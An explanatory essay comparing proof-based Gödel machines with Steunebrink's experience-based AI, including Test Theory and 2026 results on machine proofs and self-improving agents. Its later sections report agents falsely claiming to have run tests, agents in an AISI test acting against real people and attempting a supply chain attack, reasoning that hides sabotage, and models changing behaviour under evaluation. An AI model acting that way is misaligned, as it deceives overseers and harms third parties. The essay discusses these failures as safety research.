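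Some proofs about programs are useful even though they depend on assumptions, so calling such proofs "worthless" goes too far. A proof that a program never writes outside its own memory depends on assumptions about the processor, but these are few and people can test them. The objection is much stronger for a claim like "this rewrite will help for the rest of the machine's life", which depends on almost everything the machine might encounter.

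The next objection rests on Löb's theorem. Steunebrink and colleagues write that the theorem causes a proof-based system to lose trust in its future selves "progressively and necessarily", although they mention active research on workarounds. The loss is necessary for an agent that insists on proving its successor's whole theory sound. With parametric polymorphism, an agent can approve an equal successor on weaker grounds, at least for some goals. So the loss of trust looks more like an unsolved design problem than a fatal one.

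They also object that good candidates for self-modification are too hard to find. Either the designers must supply very powerful axioms, which takes tremendous foresight, or the machine must run a search that is likely to be intractable. They say most researchers skip this stage and study only whether a given change would preserve certain properties.

A footnote describes a problem that even perfect proofs would not solve. Human designers lack the wisdom to specify a flawlessly benevolent system. A machine might optimize itself perfectly towards its initial utility function, "but what if this utility function itself is flawed?" A Gödel machine judges changes by its existing utility function, so if the designers later find an error and offer a corrected function, the machine will accept it only if doing so scores higher by the faulty one. Stability is therefore valuable only to the extent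 that the original goals were right or included accepting corrections.

MIRI's researchers still had reasons to study proofs, though they did not think proofs guaranteed safety. In October 2013, the month of the interview, Muehlhauser argued in the post *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* that proofs can give more confidence than other methods, but not certainty.

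Confidence is especially important for a system that changes itself many times. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites. If the chance of corruption is one in a million, they have a 99.9% chance. Testing can rarely establish a failure rate that low. Fallenstein and Soares also argued that the problems they found matter beyond their particular formalism. On this view, logic is useful as a simple model that makes the problem of self-trust clear, even if nobody ever builds an agent that acts only on proofs.

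The two sides were closer than the word "fatally" suggests. Steunebrink and colleagues call their approach "complementary" to proof-based ones and expect that parts of an experience-based system may be formally verifiable. They reject proof as the only foundation, since no general intelligence in a complex environment could have a full set of axioms for itself and its surroundings.

### Machine proofs in 2026

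The objection about search has held up least well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The company's language model Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously in 11 days. It has 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Proofs about software are closer to what a Gödel machine needs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Such verification used to take years of expert effort, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test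 Entry Points* (2026).

Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which feed many generated inputs to code to see whether it crashes. It expressed the expected outcomes of these tests as general claims that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs of such claims for 239 test entry points, and the small trusted core of the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

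This division of labour resembles the Gödel machine's. The part that looks for proofs can be unreliable as long as the checker is sound. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if language models "hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The main difference from Schmidhuber's design is where the search starts. If a trained model gave the right proof technique a probability of one in a thousand, the slowdown factor of $10^{20}$ in the earlier example would fall to 1,000.

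Language models can also suggest what to change. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a Claude model formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and timing errors. This comes close to ex vivo self-modification, since a model was improving software that agents like it run on.

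None of these results is a target theorem. The libraries were fixed programs, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes its own prover and competes with it for time. The fuzz tests also supplied a clear statement to prove, and no such test exists for "this rewrite raises expected utility over the rest of the machine's life". Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their company sells formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the library proofs support it. According to EconoTimes, these proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

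A RISC-V processor has a published specification from which to build the model. There is no comparable specification for the surroundings of a machine that acts in a hospital or a market, and a better prover cannot identify which of the machine's axioms about those surroundings are false. A better prover also cannot correct a flawed utility function, and may only help the machine find a harmful rewrite sooner.

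## Growing a system through experience

When Muehlhauser asked about stable self-modification, Steunebrink replied that the issue was really growth. He asked how people can build an agent that grows stably from a seed, meaning a small initial program and some starting knowledge, and how much supervision, testing and correction the agent needs while it grows. He took it as settled that writing a complex AI system entirely by hand is a bad strategy.

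He was optimistic about the first question because of AERA, an architecture he had built with Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University and others in an EU-funded project. On the second, he told Muehlhauser that researchers might have to act more like parents. They would spend a lot of time with their systems, test them occasionally as schools test children, and correct them where necessary. He doubted that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and just wait.

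He worked on both anyway, which he called hedging his bets. A Gödel machine makes only changes it has proved useful, but nobody knew how to make it find such proofs in practice. AERA could already learn from observation, though without proof that any particular change would help.

### Learning to hold an interview

AERA came out of what Thórisson calls constructivist AI. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, another of Muehlhauser's interviews for MIRI, he contrasts it with "constructionist" work, in which people write every module of a system by hand. Thórisson worked that way for nearly two decades before concluding that it could not produce a machine that could handle tasks its designers had not foreseen. A constructivist system starts with a seed and some top-level goals and builds most of the rest itself. To do this, it must be able to inspect its own operation, and its program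 must consist of pieces small enough that each runs in a predictable time and can combine with others into larger programs.

AERA is built from models, each linking one pattern to another. For example, a model might link the command "grab" to a state in which an object moves with the hand. The system can run this model forwards to predict what grabbing will do, or backwards to turn the goal of moving the object into the subgoal of grabbing it. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues explain in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) that the system adds models when something happens that its existing models did not predict, and drops those that perform poorly. It cannot rewrite the part that manages its motivations, since that might let it break its designers' constraints.

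The group tested a prototype, S1, by having it observe two people in a simulated videoconference, where they saw each other as avatars with a table of objects between them. S1 received the positions of their body parts, the words from a speech recognizer, and the timing and pitch of their voices. Its seed contained a few commands (move a hand, grab, release, point), some categories such as colour and object type, and a few top-level goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which Nivel and colleagues defined as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask a new question. After observing them, S1 took over the role of either person.

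| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One person tells the other to move cubes and spheres | One person interviews the other about recycling |
| Language | A fixed set of sentence fragments | 100 words, with no grammar supplied |
| Observation time | About 2.5 minutes | About 20 hours |
| Turns observed | About 17 | About 8,000 |
| Errors afterwards | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, S1 learned to connect "there" with a pointing gesture and to work out what "it" referred to. It also learned that it could get the other person to move an object by asking. In the second, it learned to put words in the right order and to interrupt when the interview was running out of time.

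This result was impressive but narrow. The two people were developers of the system, and S1 later talked to the same people it had observed. Nivel and colleagues looked for errors by watching recordings, which in the second experiment lasted tens of minutes for each role. The experiments showed that S1 got better at interviews, but they did not test recursive self-improvement or show that S1 got better at learning. AERA could model its own operation to control itself better, but S1 did not use this ability.

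### The life of a granule

Steunebrink later defined a general class of such systems, experience-based AI (EXPAI), with AERA as the first example. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommended $196,650 for the project as part of a grants programme. Steunebrink's lab was to deliver a method for controlling how EXPAI systems grow.

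*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, the 2016 paper that criticized reliance on proof, describes the design of an EXPAI system. The system keeps all its knowledge in granules, small pieces that, like AERA's models, can make predictions or produce subgoals. People give the system requirements, which consist of goals to reach and constraints (states to avoid). The goals people set are called drives, to distinguish them from the subgoals the system works out for itself. One drive must be to keep the system's knowledge of the world up to date, so that it cannot choose to stop checking whether it has broken a constraint. A controller, which follows a fixed procedure, combines granules with goals to select actions. When resources are short, it ignores goals with low value or low confidence.

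Suppose a household robot has a reliable granule predicting that an object will rise when the robot grips and lifts it. One day a glass slips. No granule predicted this, so the system searches its recent inputs for an explanation. The glass was wet and a radio was playing, so it adds two granules: "lifting fails if the object is wet" and "lifting fails if a radio is playing".

Both granules start with very low confidence, and the controller lets them make predictions but not produce subgoals. Over the next month, the robot drops 2 of the 40 objects it lifts while the radio is playing, and 9 of the 10 wet objects it lifts. The radio granule has been right 5% of the time, so the system deletes it when it needs the memory. The wet-object granule has been right 90% of the time, so its confidence rises and the controller starts to use it in planning. The robot might now dry a glass before lifting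 it. If the granule stays reliable, the system may later merge it into a more general one or compile it into faster machine code.

The evidence for a change thus comes after it is made, whereas a Gödel machine needs a proof beforehand. In his talk *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, which shares its title with the AERA report, Steunebrink (2017) called this later evidence a "backward-looking" proof. He wanted self-modifications to be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible.

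An EXPAI system cannot modify the routines that generate its subgoals, so people can revise its requirements while it runs. A Gödel machine may rewrite any of its code, but it accepts a corrected utility function only if the change is an improvement under the old one. An EXPAI system cannot block corrections in this way, which is an advantage if its designers expect to make mistakes. The advantage lasts only while those routines stay fixed, and Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming cannot stop a system from bypassing its drives in more sophisticated ways, such as by altering its own hardware.

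### Whether small changes are safe

Steunebrink and colleagues argue that an EXPAI system can improve itself recursively without searching for proofs. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. The world has regularities that a system can exploit. It is not too deceptive or adversarial, especially while a teacher protects the system in its early stages.
2. Granules determine everything the system does, and it constantly adds, deletes and compresses them. Learning is therefore a thorough form of self-modification.
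3. Curiosity gives the system goals that fill gaps in its knowledge, so it keeps gathering useful experience and improves.
4. It uses its improved knowledge to pursue both its drives and its curiosity, so the improvement is recursive.

They consider the changes safe without requiring proof in advance because each one is small, starts with low confidence and captures a pattern the system has observed.

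The assumption about the world fits poorly with their criticism that proofs don't help in adversarial circumstances. A teacher can make the assumption true for a while, but an attacker could later feed the system misleading experience. For example, a thief could return borrowed parcels a hundred times, until a delivery robot has a highly rated granule for trusting that person with parcels.

An EXPAI system's improvement is also recursive in a weaker sense than a Gödel machine's. The system learns more and can choose better experiments, but the processes that add, delete and compress granules appear to stay the same, whereas a Gödel machine can replace its method of search. The argument doesn't show that an EXPAI system's improvements would keep getting better rather than level off.

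The claim that small changes are safe is the weakest part, because a small change can have a large effect. For example, a granule might predict that a certain valve is safe to open. Its low initial confidence protects the system only until supporting evidence accumulates, and ordinary experience provides little evidence about rare disasters. A granule that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 100 trials in a row. If opening the valve then causes an explosion, deleting the granule will not undo the damage. Curiosity adds to the risk, because the system may act just to test a granule that still has low confidence.

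Granules also work in combination, so a ten-step plan may break a constraint even if every step is reliable. An EXPAI system is supposed to simulate the effects of a goal before committing to it, which should catch some of these violations. But the simulation relies on the same granules and will miss whatever they leave out.

Steunebrink and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They distinguish "epistemological integrity", where a change does not break existing knowledge and skills, from "action integrity", where the resulting abilities do not lead to actions that violate constraints. A robot that learns to pick locks loses none of its existing skills, but it may now enter a neighbour's house. The argument about small, tentative changes concerns epistemological integrity. For action integrity, they rely on teaching and testing.

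### Test Theory

Steunebrink and his colleagues call their planned method Test Theory. A test has five parts: a set of requirements that defines a task, an agent, pressure, a stakeholder who evaluates the agent, and consequences. The stakeholder may deploy the agent, teach it more or scrap it. If a test shows that the requirements were wrong, the stakeholder corrects them.

Pressure means that the agent has to work close to breaking a constraint, either one set by the task or a long-term one, such as not harming people. A tester might ask the household robot to clear a kitchen in ten minutes while a toddler wanders around. If the robot slows down near the child and finishes late, it has correctly put the child's safety ahead of the deadline. Testers should begin with situations in which failure would do little harm.

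The tests should also measure how well the agent understands what it has learned. In the paper's example, an agent is shown a picture of an upside-down table. If it only answers yes or no when asked whether this is a table, it shows very little understanding. It shows more if it explains that the object could serve as a table if turned over, and more still if it works out that it can climb on a table to reach something high. An agent with good understanding should also recognize when conditions are getting harder and report that it is less confident. Steunebrink and colleagues think the agent can earn trust through such reports, even if its performance eventually collapses without any other warning.

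In the 2017 talk, Steunebrink also argued that only something at least as powerful as an AI can control it, so an AI much more powerful than humans would have to control itself. Its ethical values must therefore stabilize while people can still switch it off, before it can stop them by force or persuasion. This puts more of the responsibility on teachers than on programmers.

In EXPAI, people can correct a flawed goal as long as they can update the requirements. After the deadline, when the values have stabilized and people have lost direct control, a mistake in those values is as hard to fix as a flawed utility function in a Gödel machine. The teachers also have to notice the deadline before it passes. The 2016 paper says that testing must happen before the system becomes capable of deception, but not how testers would know that it isn't already capable of it.

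### What newer systems show about tests

Some recent AI systems provide evidence about relying on tests instead of proofs, though none is an EXPAI system. They run on large language models, whose knowledge is not divided into granules that the system can rate and delete one at a time.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with coding benchmarks. Their system starts with a single coding agent, whose underlying language model never changes. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies its test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real software projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming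 languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive was important because some useful changes lowered performance at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. A Gödel machine could have accepted such changes only by proving that they would improve performance later. The system did worse when Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive, so that it always built on its latest working version. The gains also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

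This supports Steunebrink's view that a program can improve itself a great deal without proving anything. But the same paper describes "objective hacking", in which an agent improved its score without solving the problem. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run software tests and that they had passed, when it had not run them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues scored agents on how well they prevented such false reports, and found that objective hacking was more common when the agents could see the checking code. An EXPAI system may be unable to rewrite its requirements, but it could still meet them in a way that nobody intended. S1's goal of pleasing the interviewer, for example, required only that the interviewer say "thank you" or ask another question.

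Even a test that no agent can cheat may stop being useful. In a July 2026 blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, report that their searches stalled when the evaluator stayed fixed. Once the agents were good enough, its scores no longer showed which was best. They therefore improve the evaluators too. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period so that its scores are comparable. Another evaluator can then replace it by doing better on a set of examples with known answers, and the system erases the old evaluator's scores.

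*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, reports that this method produced a coding agent that solved 82.1% of unseen tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. In the July experiments, AI reviewers serving as evaluators accepted papers written by AI up to 1.91 times as readily as papers by humans. The researchers corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted.

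Test Theory also calls for alternating lessons and tests as the agent grows. But the Cambridge method depends on examples with trusted answers, such as human grades for mathematical proofs. As Iacob and colleagues acknowledge, this limits the evaluation to what those examples can measure. It is hard to see what the equivalent examples would be for good values, particularly in situations the teachers have not thought of.

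Testing also carries risks. Test Theory starts with situations in which failure would do little harm, but testers can misjudge what a failure might involve. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had access to the open internet and that the testers had disabled some safety filters. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack.

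An agent's own reports may not be reliable either. In another AISI evaluation, testers gave models a history that contained reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible conduct, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Test Theory relies on agents reporting honestly when they are losing confidence, so such a mismatch would undermine it.

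Tests of values are also less informative if the agent recognizes them as tests. In the same evaluation, AISI warns that models may notice that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. An EXPAI agent might do the same, because it learns from patterns and could learn to recognize pressure tests as unusual situations. If good behaviour in tests leads to more freedom afterwards, a granule that predicts this would get a high rating. However, people could look for such a granule. Thórisson told MIRI that one can "open the hood and take a look inside" systems like AERA, because they use explicit logic. The search might be long in a system with many granules, but the knowledge in a language model is even harder to read.

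### The Holon system

In 2017 Steunebrink said that under EXPAI a system needs no reasoning or proofs about its self-modifications. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) gives reasoning a larger role. It describes a system that reasons about its own model of the world with methods from category theory, the mathematical study of how structures combine. The system still learns from failed predictions, but it also uses techniques from software verification.

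Its central principle is compositionality, which means that one can work out a whole's properties from those of its parts. The system must be able to determine whether combining parts preserves a desired property. A factory robot could then check that a new plan made of familiar steps never takes it into a forbidden area. The argument for small changes lacked this kind of check, which is needed because granules that are safe separately may not be safe together.

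The 2022 paper is a short outline and reports no experiments. The method can protect only properties that someone has specified, and its conclusions depend on the system's model of its surroundings. For example, a robot that is wrong about its own position could correctly derive that its plan is safe and still drive into the forbidden area.
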